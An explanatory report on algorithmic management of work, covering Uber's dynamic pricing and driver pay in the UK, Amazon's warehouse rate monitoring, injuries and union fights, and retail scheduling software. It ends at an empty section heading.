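British drivers have more rights than most American ones. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that they are "workers", a legal category between employee and self-employed that entitles them to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The Court also upheld a tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged into the app and available to take a trip. Uber still pays them only for the time they spend driving to a pickup and carrying the passenger. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that waiting time therefore costs Uber almost nothing, so it can put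 more drivers on the road without raising its wage bill.

### One trip under two pay rules

When Uber started in the UK, distance and duration determined the fare, and the company kept a fixed commission, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Its algorithm uses the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

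At hypothetical rates of £1.75 a mile and 20p a minute, an eight-mile trip lasting 30 minutes costs £20 under Uber's old formula, and the driver gets £15. If demand is high and Uber charges 50% more, the driver's pay also rises by 50%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber can raise the fare to £30 and offer the driver only slightly more than £15. It can also pay more than the fare to persuade a driver to take an unpopular trip.

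| | Passenger pays | Driver gets | Uber keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commission, normal demand | £20 | £15 | £5 (25%) |
| Fixed commission, high demand | £30 | £22.50 | £7.50 (25%) |
| Dynamic pricing, high demand | £30 | £17 | £13 (43%) |
| Dynamic pricing, low demand | £16 | £17 | −£1 |

A driver offered £17 for a trip does not see the fare the passenger pays. Uber removed fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the start of 2025 it began showing drivers its average weekly commission, but not the commission on each trip. Uber had recognised the GMB union in 2021, yet drivers who took part in the Oxford research complained that they had no say in the change.

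### The Oxford study

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, obtained the missing fares through data protection law, which entitles people in the UK and the European Union to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by former Uber driver James Farrar. Drivers authorised the group to request their data from Uber, which typically sent 40 to 45 files for each person. The files had no trip numbers, so the researchers matched payments to trips by timestamp. The dataset covers 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

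Hourly pay depends heavily on whether waiting counts as work. If the driver in the example waits 20 minutes, drives 10 minutes to the pickup and earns £15 for the 30-minute trip, hourly pay is £15 under the tribunal's definition and £22.50 under Uber's. From 2020 to 2024, drivers averaged £15.98 an hour under the tribunal's definition and £29.46 under Uber's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance.

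Drivers' average hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell 14 per cent, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. On Uber's definition, which excludes waiting time, it fell only 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Drivers blamed the longer waits on a recruitment drive, and one said there were 10,000 new drivers on the road. The figures are adjusted for inflation using the retail prices index, which usually rises faster than the UK's main measure of consumer prices, so the real fall was probably somewhat smaller than 14 per cent.

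Uber's median commission rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half the fare. The mean stayed at 25 per cent, which supports Uber's statement that its average share had not changed, but a mean of percentages gives a low fare the same weight as a high one. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its mean commission is 25 per cent, yet it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found that on higher fares Uber took a larger percentage and drivers earned less per minute.

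They also calculated how much Uber kept from each hour that drivers spent on trips, before deducting its other costs. This amount rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The comparison probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier period includes a year in which Uber's commission was 20 per cent, and the paper reports no inflation adjustment for these figures, although British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods.

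The researchers tracked the 114 drivers with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Ninety-three earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay across all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07, apparently without adjusting for inflation. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and did not differ clearly in experience or hours. Those who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered them.

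The evidence on predictability is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and tested how well it predicted pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. Training on 2021 and predicting 2022 gave 0.84. Training on 2022 and predicting 2023 gave −54, so what drivers had learned about good trips may have become useless. But training on 2023 and predicting 2024 gave 0.89, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern. Oddly, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 when predicting 2023. Uber changed how it recorded some payments in 2022, which may explain part of the drop to −54.

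The drivers were volunteers and made up a small share of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. People who have already had trouble with Uber are more likely to sign up for help with a data request. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes in 2023, such as the number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic. Comparing cities that switched at different times would help, but Uber has not published the dates. The finding that commission now varies from trip to trip does not depend on such a comparison, because it follows directly from the new rules.

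Uber said it did "not recognise the figures", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also told the trade news site TaxiPoint that its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025. That total depends on how many people drive and for how long, so it is consistent with a fall in hourly pay. The BBC described the research as commissioned by Worker Info Exchange, whereas the paper calls it a partnership and lists Oxford funding. Worker Info Exchange campaigns against Uber and helped to choose what the researchers measured.

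### Evidence from other countries

Studies elsewhere have found similar results, though none is a direct replication. The OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025) describes a second study from the same month, by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, which examined Uber's American business and found that the algorithm had sharply raised the company's profits. When Shipt, an American delivery company, introduced a new pay algorithm, some workers gained and others lost, much as in London.

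Worker Info Exchange International, the campaign's Dutch-based arm, commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses for a lawsuit. According to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (Richardson, 2026), Oxera put the average loss at €7,500 a year since 2022 for affected Dutch drivers and £5,300 a year since 2021 for affected British drivers. Oxera also estimated that British drivers' real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44, close to the Oxford figure of £3.14, though the two figures cover different periods.

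For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people involved in the industry. Workers complained of opaque pay, sudden rate changes and penalties that could wipe out a week's income. Many believed that people behind the app were making these decisions. The sample is too small to measure how much anyone lost.

### Different pay for the same work

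The most influential criticism of this kind of pay comes from the American legal scholar Veena Dubal. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) defines the term as paying individual workers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using changing formulas based on detailed data about location, demand and each worker's behaviour. Dubal uses "discrimination" in the economic sense of charging or paying people differently, which need not involve race or sex. Drawing on research among drivers in California, Dubal argues that the practice makes work resemble gambling because people cannot know what an hour will earn them. Dubal proposes a ban, on the grounds that drivers who understood the formula would still face unpredictable pay.

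The stronger charge against Uber is that it offers two drivers different amounts for the same trip because of what it knows about them. Pay that varies by place and hour is not enough to prove this. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that its focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' preferences and behaviour. Booth (2026) reports, in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, that drivers in a European lawsuit say Uber already sets pay this way. The Oxford results are consistent with the charge but do not prove it. Pay diverged between drivers who had previously earned similar amounts, but they may have taken different trips, and the data do not show the same trip being offered to two drivers.

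Economists who defend flexible prices argue that if a fare stays fixed when a concert ends, more people request cars than there are drivers nearby. The app then sends drivers from further away, each spends longer reaching the passenger, and the city's drivers complete fewer trips just when people want more. A higher price discourages some passengers and attracts drivers. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Juan Camilo Castillo estimated from Uber data for Houston that surge pricing, which raises fares at busy times, made passengers better off by about 3.6 per cent of total fares compared with uniform pricing, while drivers as a group lost about 1 per cent.

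Drivers' waiting time can also rise for reasons unrelated to how a company splits the fare. Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle studied American cities where Uber raised its basic fares. Drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but returned to their old level after about eight weeks, because drivers spent more of their time without a passenger. Drivers can join or log on whenever they like, so better pay per trip tends to attract more of them until the extra waiting cancels the gain.

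These arguments support prices that change with demand. They do not require Uber to hide the fare or vary its commission, since a surge under the old rule also raised the driver's pay. Setting pay separately for each driver needs its own justification. Suppose two passengers want trips, and the two available drivers would accept £10 and £14. If each fare is £16 and Uber must offer both drivers the same amount, it does best to offer £10, keep £6 and leave one passenger without a ride. With individual offers, it can pay £10 and £14, keep £8 in total and serve both passengers. If each fare is £20, Uber does best under a single rate to pay both drivers £14. With individual offers, it pays one of them £10, so the same two trips take place and that driver earns £4 less.

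Individual pay can therefore produce more trips, but it also lets the company pay each driver little more than the least they will accept, so that almost all the gain from the deal goes to the company. The company needs some power over wages to do this, because a driver who can easily switch to a rival app will turn down a low offer.

### Data rights in court

A single driver's file cannot show whether another driver was paid more for similar work, so drivers have to pool their records. The Oxford researchers also warn that getting the files often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, which few drivers could manage alone.

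The same European data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority applied this rule to Uber's practice of automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events from 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

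In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International asked the Amsterdam District Court to apply the same rule to pay. Its claim covers more than 240,000 drivers in the UK and six EU countries, according to the OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026). The organisation argues that Uber's offers and its allocation of trips are automated decisions with significant effects, and seeks compensation and an order for Uber to stop. Significant effects will be harder to establish than in the suspension case, because a suspended driver loses all income from the app, while a driver can refuse a low offer and any one offer matters little. The claimants' best answer is that the offers together determine how much a driver earns. If they win, Uber might have to change how it sets pay, but the GDPR does not entitle drivers to any particular rate.

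### Disclosure to worker representatives

Spanish law entitles worker representatives, as well as individuals, to information about algorithms. In 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a courier for the delivery app Glovo was an employee. The government then negotiated the 2021 Rider Law with the main unions and employers' associations. The law presumes that app couriers are employees when the company manages them by algorithm. It also requires every company with a works council, including those outside the platform economy, to tell the council about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal.

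The Rider Law doesn't entitle the works council to the program's source code or require the council's consent. A council could learn that refusing shifts lowers a courier's score, for example, and then negotiate over it, but the company could keep the rule. For any of this to happen, couriers first need to be employees. Glovo kept treating most of its couriers as self-employed for years after the law took effect, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from it in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

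The European Union adopted a broader version in its Platform Work Directive of 2024, which applies to ride-hailing, delivery and other app-based work. If a platform controls how someone works, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and decision systems, may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, and must have a human make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. They must also give workers a private channel for contacting one another, and consult workers' representatives before changing the systems. The rules on transparency and human review also cover self-employed people, but the duty to consult covers only those with an employment relationship. The Directive does not set pay or ban individual rates. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for employers that use AI.

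Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic met parts of the Directive. Germany and Denmark had not published a draft, while France had begun one but expected to be late.

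Unions warn that some governments plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a whistle-blower directive. This does not directly help drivers in London, because the UK left the EU in 2020.

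### Bargaining rights for app drivers

Information is more useful to drivers who can bargain over it. Uber classifies its American drivers as independent contractors, so the National Labor Relations Act does not cover them. Competition law is another obstacle, because self-employed people who agree on a price can be guilty of price-fixing. Seattle passed an ordinance in 2015 to let drivers bargain, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that it was not exempt from competition law, partly because Washington State did not supervise the prices that would result.

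Massachusetts voters approved a law to address that problem in November 2024. A union that collects signatures from a quarter of the state's active drivers can bargain for all of them, and companies may negotiate jointly, which makes this a form of sectoral bargaining. The state's labour secretary must approve any agreement, so that the state supervises the result. California passed a similar law in October 2025 after Uber and Lyft reached a deal with legislators and a union. In return, the companies got lower insurance requirements. Drivers in both states remain independent contractors. A union with these rights could ask for a minimum share of each fare or for paid waiting time, which would address the two largest changes in the Oxford data. Colorado's narrower law requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip.

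The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026 after two years of negotiation. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention requires governments to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they do the work and are paid. It also covers pay and algorithmic management. Under it, workers have the rights to organise and bargain collectively whatever their legal status, so those rights would cover American drivers whom Uber treats as contractors. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and the United States has never ratified the organisation's two main conventions on those rights, from 1948 and 1949.

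## Work quotas and monitoring in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon pays its warehouse staff by the hour, so its software affects their pace and job security more directly than their pay. The scanner that shows a worker which item to fetch also records how long the worker took, and managers can use that record to discipline or dismiss workers. A unionised American employer would have to bargain over this kind of monitoring, but no Amazon warehouse in the United States has a union contract.

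### How scans become a work rate

Workers have given the fullest account of the system. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 people from 16 Amazon fulfilment centres in 12 American states. They found the workers through three online forums, which they followed between 2020 and 2022, so the interviews describe the system as it was several years ago.

A worker starts the shift by scanning the barcode on their badge, which links every later scan to that person. A picker, who takes items off the shelves, then scans a container, the shelf location and the item. The software counts the items picked per hour, which workers call their rate, and times the gaps between scans. Many workstations display the rate throughout the shift, and managers can follow it on their laptops.

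Workers on the forums said the standard for a newly hired picker was just over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. That allows about 18 seconds an item at first and less than 9 at the peak. If the target is 240 an hour and a conveyor jam stops work for six minutes, the picker has to pick an item every 13.5 seconds for the rest of the hour, instead of every 15, to meet it. One interviewee said that even 15-minute breaks counted against the rate, and that managers treated 99.6 per cent of the target as underperformance unless they accepted an excuse.

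The software also flags gaps between scans as "time off task", which interviewees said happened after two to five minutes. A manager may then ask for an explanation and can clear the record or issue a warning. The system does not detect some jobs, such as restocking stations or training new staff, so the worker appears idle unless someone enters a code by hand. Several interviewees said that a good relationship with a manager helped to get errors corrected.

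In 2022 Vice published internal documents that set out the penalties for time off task at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse. Thirty minutes in a day led to a written warning. Two hours in a day, or 30 minutes on three days within a year, could lead to dismissal. There were separate penalties for low work rates. In 2019 The Verge reported that Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in roughly a year at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 employees. A lawyer for Amazon had written that the system generated warnings and dismissals automatically, though the company said supervisors could override them.

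The rate counts scans, which don't always match the work done. Some pickers told Cheon and Erickson that they printed copies of the barcodes and scanned them in one place. A stower, who puts goods on shelves, would scan one book ten times and then shelve all ten copies together. Managers could also edit the records, and one worker said managers hid hours to improve their own figures. The researchers could not check these accounts inside a warehouse, and with 16 volunteers from online forums they could not tell how common the practices are. The accounts do suggest that Amazon's figures can be wrong in either direction.

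### What Amazon has changed

Amazon stopped disciplining workers for low work rates for part of 2020, during the pandemic, and later resumed. In June 2021 it began averaging time off task over a longer period, so that one bad day would count for less. Amazon says it tracks time off task primarily to find problems with equipment or processes, and secondarily to identify underperforming workers.

Amazon now says it has no fixed quotas. It says it assesses each person over a long period against the performance of the whole site, lets workers look up their own figures, and encourages them to take short breaks for water or stretching. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, told shareholders in 2021 that Amazon dismissed fewer than 2.6 per cent of employees for being unable to do their jobs. That is far below the Baltimore figure, which comes from one site in an earlier period.

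A standard based on other people's speed can be harder to meet than a fixed one. If Amazon warns the slowest 5 per cent of a team, for example, someone will get a warning however fast the team works, and each person who speeds up makes the standard harder for the others to meet. Tricks that inflate a worker's recorded rate would also make it harder for the others.

### Injuries and pace

Employers must report injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, used these reports to calculate that Amazon's warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2022, against 3.2 at other warehouses. It counted an injury as serious if the worker had to miss work or move to lighter duties. Amazon employed 36 per cent of American warehouse workers, but 53 per cent of the serious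 injuries happened in its warehouses.

Amazon objects to the comparison, saying that it records even minor injuries diligently and should be compared with other very large warehouses, where its injury rate is close to the average. But Amazon runs so many of the very large warehouses that it largely determines their average. Its warehouses also raise the 2022 average for the whole industry to about 4.4, so Amazon's rate is about 50 per cent above the industry average but twice that of all other employers. More diligent recording could explain part of the gap, but it is less likely to explain the gap in injuries that keep people away from their normal job.

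In December 2024 the staff of the Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published the results of an 18-month investigation. They found that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers had been nearly twice as likely to get hurt as those at other warehouses in each of the previous seven years.

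The report's most important evidence came from Amazon's own studies. In 2020 an Amazon team working on a study called Project Soteria found a link between pace and injuries and recommended keeping the pandemic pause on discipline for low rates, but managers declined. Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a worker could make about 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift before the risk of back injury rose. A picker working at the 420 an hour that workers described for peak season would reach that limit in under five hours. Amazon tested software that would make pickers take short breaks but did not adopt it.

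Amazon replied that the report relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It said that a second internal team had reviewed Project Soteria and found its analysis unsound, and that a judge in Washington State had rejected the state's claim that the pace of work was hazardous. It also said that between 2019 and 2023 its US injury rate had fallen by more than a quarter, and its rate of injuries causing lost time by about three-quarters. The fall in lost-time injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because an employer can reduce lost time by giving injured workers lighter duties. Both sides' figures can be right, because an injury rate can fall considerably and remain well above that of competitors.

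In Ontario, by contrast, injuries that kept Amazon staff off work rose from 1.39 per 100 workers in 2019 to 3.55 in 2025, according to workers' compensation records cited in Unifor's *Amazon workers head into peak season with a union contract* (2026). Claims rose from 655 to 1,002 in the last year alone. Most were for sprains and strains, and overexertion was the leading cause. Unifor, a Canadian union, is trying to organise Amazon's workers. It gives no figures for other Ontario warehouses, so the rise could partly reflect a change across the industry.

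Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states for *Pain Points* (2023). Forty-one per cent said they had been injured on the job, and 69 per cent said they had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion. Amazon dismissed the study as a social media survey by groups with an ulterior motive. The researchers did recruit through social media advertisements, which people in pain may be more likely to answer. The 41 per cent also counts injuries over a worker's whole time at Amazon, including minor ones, so it is not comparable with OSHA's annual rates.

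### Injuries after robots arrive

In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves to pickers who stand in one place. The pickers are spared miles of walking but lose the pauses between items. Reveal, an investigative news organisation, obtained internal injury records for 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were about 50 per cent more common in those with robots. It reported that targets rose from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400.

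Amazon reported the opposite for 2022, with recorded injuries 15 per cent lower and lost-time injuries 18 per cent lower at sites with robots. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the robots, because the sites also differ in age, size, products and staff.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran follow Amazon's warehouses over time. They estimate that robots reduced severe injuries by about 40 per cent and increased less severe ones by about 77 per cent. Robots probably prevent falls and heavy lifting while making the remaining work faster and more repetitive. If so, Amazon could reduce the harm by slowing the pace of work, which a union could ask for without opposing the robots.

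### Laws on warehouse quotas

California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas, AB 701, in 2021. It applies to employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. They must give each worker a written description of every quota, including any penalty for missing it. They may not discipline anyone for missing an undisclosed quota, or set quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who believe a quota has broken these rules can ask for its description and for 90 days of their own speed data, which the employer must supply within 21 days. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

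AB 701 doesn't limit how fast anyone has to work. A warehouse can demand 400 items an hour if it discloses the figure and leaves time for breaks and safe working. The law is therefore mainly useful for giving workers evidence, for example that anyone who takes a full break can't meet a target.

In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 per violation, for 59,017 violations of AB 701 at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon had argued that it did not have to provide written quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly such a system, since workers did not know how fast they had to go to avoid discipline. Amazon appealed, repeating that it had no fixed quotas. AB 701 defines a quota as a standard that requires someone to work at a specified speed, or complete a set number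 of tasks in a set time, or risk punishment. Amazon's reading fits this definition if no number exists, but it would let any employer avoid the law by ranking workers instead.

New York's law, in force since June 2023, also covers standards that divide a worker's time into working and not working, as Amazon's "time off task" measure does. Workers can obtain six months of speed data, both their own and combined figures for colleagues doing similar work, so they can see whether a target is unusual. Another New York law, in force since June 2025, requires warehouse employers to identify tasks that cause strain injuries and reduce the risk. Minnesota's quota law requires the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30 per cent above the industry's. Washington and Oregon have also passed quota laws, but the governor of Illinois vetoed one in 2025.

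Federal regulators have a weaker legal basis for action because OSHA has no specific rule on repetitive strain and must rely on employers' general duty to prevent serious hazards. In December 2024, OSHA settled ten cases against Amazon. The company paid $145,000 and agreed to measures against strain injuries across its American warehouses, and OSHA withdrew nine of the ten citations.

### How monitoring affects organising

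An employer can use speed data to resist a union even if it collected the data only to manage work. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, analysed 142 documents on union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, 58 of them about Amazon. They describe how employers used digital tools to watch organisers, keep workers apart, send anti-union messages and replace the work of strikers.

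Business Insider reported in 2020 that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, scored its stores for the risk of unionisation using staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations. An employer with such scores can fix complaints or send in consultants before organisers have collected many union cards. During the 2021 election at Bessemer, Alabama, Amazon sent anti-union messages through the app that workers needed for their shifts. The workers rejected the union by 1,798 votes to 738.

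A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping its work, but Amazon can send orders to another warehouse. When workers at eight Amazon sites, including Staten Island, struck in December 2024, the company said it would still deliver packages on time. Because Amazon can reroute orders, workers at a single site can win less in pay and conditions by striking than if their warehouse were the only one that could fill the orders.

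Attendance software can also discourage strikes. According to The Left Hook's *The Amazon Bargaining Order Is a Rare Bright Spot*, Amazon deducted strikers' absences from their unpaid time off and could fire workers who used it up. A settlement with the Teamsters restored the time and protects future strikers at all 1,300 of Amazon's American facilities.

Reiber and colleagues cannot show how much these tools matter. They chose campaigns in which journalists had already reported a significant role for technology, so their sample does not indicate how often employers behave this way. They used only public documents and deliberately left out employers' accounts, and one of them had organised at Boston University. Some of the tools also had other purposes. Amazon, for example, introduced its cameras to keep workers apart during the pandemic, and it is hard to tell from workers' complaints when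 it used them against organisers. The study also does not compare campaigns with and without digital tools. Workers at the Staten Island warehouse voted for a union in 2022, by 2,654 to 2,131, despite Amazon's monitoring there.

### Amazon and the Teamsters

More than four years after that vote, Amazon has not bargained with the Staten Island union, which has since joined the Teamsters. On 1 April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board ordered it to do so and to post a notice for 60 days. In *Amazon.com Services LLC and Amazon Labor Union* (2026), the Board held that Amazon had already raised its objections to the election or could have raised them earlier. The two Republican members gave no opinion on whether the Board had been right to certify the union. The Democratic member would also have made Amazon compensate workers for losses caused by its refusal to bargain.

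Amazon calls the certification "wrong on the facts and the law" (Smith, 2026, *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain Despite Company's Objections*). Refusing to bargain lets it challenge the election in court, because an employer cannot appeal directly against a union's certification and must first refuse to bargain and lose before the Board (Kingston, 2026, *NLRB ordered Amazon to bargain with Staten Island workers*). Amazon also accuses the union of winning through threats and intimidation.

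The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In June the court refused to move it to New York, where the election took place, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Challenge to NYC Union Victory Stays in Fifth Circuit* (2026). Amazon and the union filed briefs on 16 October, and both said the court could decide without a hearing. In a separate lawsuit, Amazon argues that the Board's structure is unconstitutional.

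Even if Amazon loses, it will only have to bargain, and can still refuse to slow the work. The union could ask for a written rate, a limit on the use of time-off-task records, and arbitration of dismissals. It would bargain only for warehouse associates, because the bargaining unit excludes truck drivers, seasonal staff and the employees who work on the robots. The delay may have weakened the union, since many of those who voted in 2022 have probably left. The New York Times reported in 2021 that, before the pandemic, turnover among Amazon's hourly staff was about 150 per cent a year.

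The Teamsters also won a ruling in San Francisco on 22 June 2026, when an NLRB judge found that Amazon had broken the law at a delivery centre by neither recognising the union nor asking for an election. The judge had to apply *Cemex*, the 2023 precedent that the Board's General Counsel wants to challenge. Amazon is appealing (Bhutani, 2026, *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain With Teamsters at San Francisco Facility*), which may give the Board's Republican majority a chance to replace *Cemex*, according to Law360's *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility*.

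Many of the drivers who deliver Amazon's packages work for contractors. The Teamsters argue that Amazon is also their employer because it controls much of how they work. Noah (2026) wrote in *How Jeff Bezos’s Surrender to Trump Freed Him to Dodge Labor Laws*, an opinion column critical of Amazon, that the National Labor Relations Board no longer disputes the company's claim that it is not their employer. Unless that changes, these drivers will have to bargain with contractors that Amazon can replace.

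The only Amazon warehouse in North America with a union contract is in Delta, British Columbia, where an agreement with Unifor took effect in November 2026. The contract covers hundreds of workers, and Amazon has said it will fight it, according to ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026).

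## Scheduling software in shops and restaurants

Scheduling software in shops and restaurants has more influence over how many hours people get than Amazon's software, which mostly affects how fast people work during a shift. Most shop and restaurant workers are paid by the hour, so their income can change from week to week even when their wage stays the same.

### From sales forecast to rota

Large retailers usually forecast a store's demand by starting with its sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, 2018). An algorithm then adjusts these numbers for business trends, the weather and other factors. Retailers such as Gap record sales and customer numbers every 15 minutes, so software can forecast each quarter-hour separately.

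A second formula converts the forecast into a number of staff. *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024) describes three ways to do this. The simplest, a productivity standard, makes staffing proportional to demand. If a shop expects each employee to sell $100 of goods an hour, it needs four people for a quarter-hour with forecast sales of $100, and three if the forecast is $75. A service standard provides enough staff to serve a fixed share of customers at all times. An economic standard adds staff as long as the extra sales bring in more than the extra labour costs.

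The software then divides the hours among the staff. It fills the full-timers' weeks first and gives part-timers what remains, within the times they have said they can work. Part-timers usually offer far more hours than the store needs, so the software gives many people a few hours each. They can generally rule out times they cannot work, but often have little say over which of the remaining hours they get.

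Managers can change the rota, but they must stay within a labour budget. When a Gap store exceeded its budget, the whole district received an email with that store highlighted in red. Gap's software also treated workers as interchangeable and could not copy one week's rota into the next, so a manager who wanted to give someone regular shifts had to override it.

More changes come after the manager has posted the rota. At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours, although retailers commonly assume that changing demand makes late rota changes unavoidable. Managers blamed much of the remaining variation on head office, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by executives and added at least 100 hours of work to prepare for it.

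### One part-timer's pay

Williams and colleagues print the rota of a Gap part-timer whose shifts started anywhere from 5 a.m. to 3.30 p.m. The posted hours over four weeks were 17.5, 22.25, 13 and 19.25. At a hypothetical $15 an hour, weekly pay would be $262.50, $333.75, $195 and $288.75, with the best week paying 71 per cent more than the worst.

Now suppose the manager makes three late changes to the 13-hour week.

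| Posted shift | Late change | Hours worked | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m. to 9.30 a.m. | A delivery does not arrive, so the manager cancels the shift | 0 | $0 |
| 3.30 p.m. to 8 p.m. | The manager moves the shift two hours earlier | 4.5 | $67.50 |
| 3.30 p.m. to 7.30 p.m. | The shop is quiet, so the manager sends the worker home an hour early | 3 | $45 |
| Total: 13 hours, $195 | | 7.5 | $112.50 |

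The worker loses $82.50 and may already have paid for childcare during the cancelled shift.

### Surveys of schedules and health

The best data on American work schedules come from the Shift Project, run by the sociologists Daniel Schneider of Harvard and Kristen Harknett of the University of California. It recruits hourly workers at large chains through advertisements on Facebook and, more recently, Instagram. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2019) uses answers from 27,792 workers at 80 retail and food companies in 2016 and 2017. About a third knew their schedule less than a week ahead. In the month before they were surveyed, 26 per cent had been on call and half had worked a "clopening", a closing shift followed by the next opening shift. On average, a worker's longest and shortest weeks in a month differed by 32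 per cent.

Workers with unstable schedules also had worse health. Among those who had had a shift cancelled, 64 per cent reported psychological distress and 82 per cent poor sleep, compared with 43 and 72 per cent of other workers, after adjusting for age, pay, family circumstances and other factors. Unstable schedules were more strongly linked to distress, sleep and happiness than hourly wages were. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show that the schedules caused the distress. Workers who were already struggling may have been more likely to get bad shifts, or to answer the survey's advertisement.

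Schedules do not seem to have improved much since. Schneider and Harknett (2026) report in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* that between 2023 and 2025, 59 per cent of service workers regularly had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and 63 per cent had had a shift moved in the past month. PYMNTS's *Only 21% of Labor Economy Gets Week's Notice for Schedule Changes* reports on a separate survey of what it calls "Labor Economy" workers, in which 26 per cent had received less pay than they expected in at least one recent pay period because of schedule changes. Only 10 per cent said their employer paid them when it cancelled or shortened a shift.

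None of these figures isolates the effect of software, since a manager with a spreadsheet can also post a rota late.

### The trial at Gap

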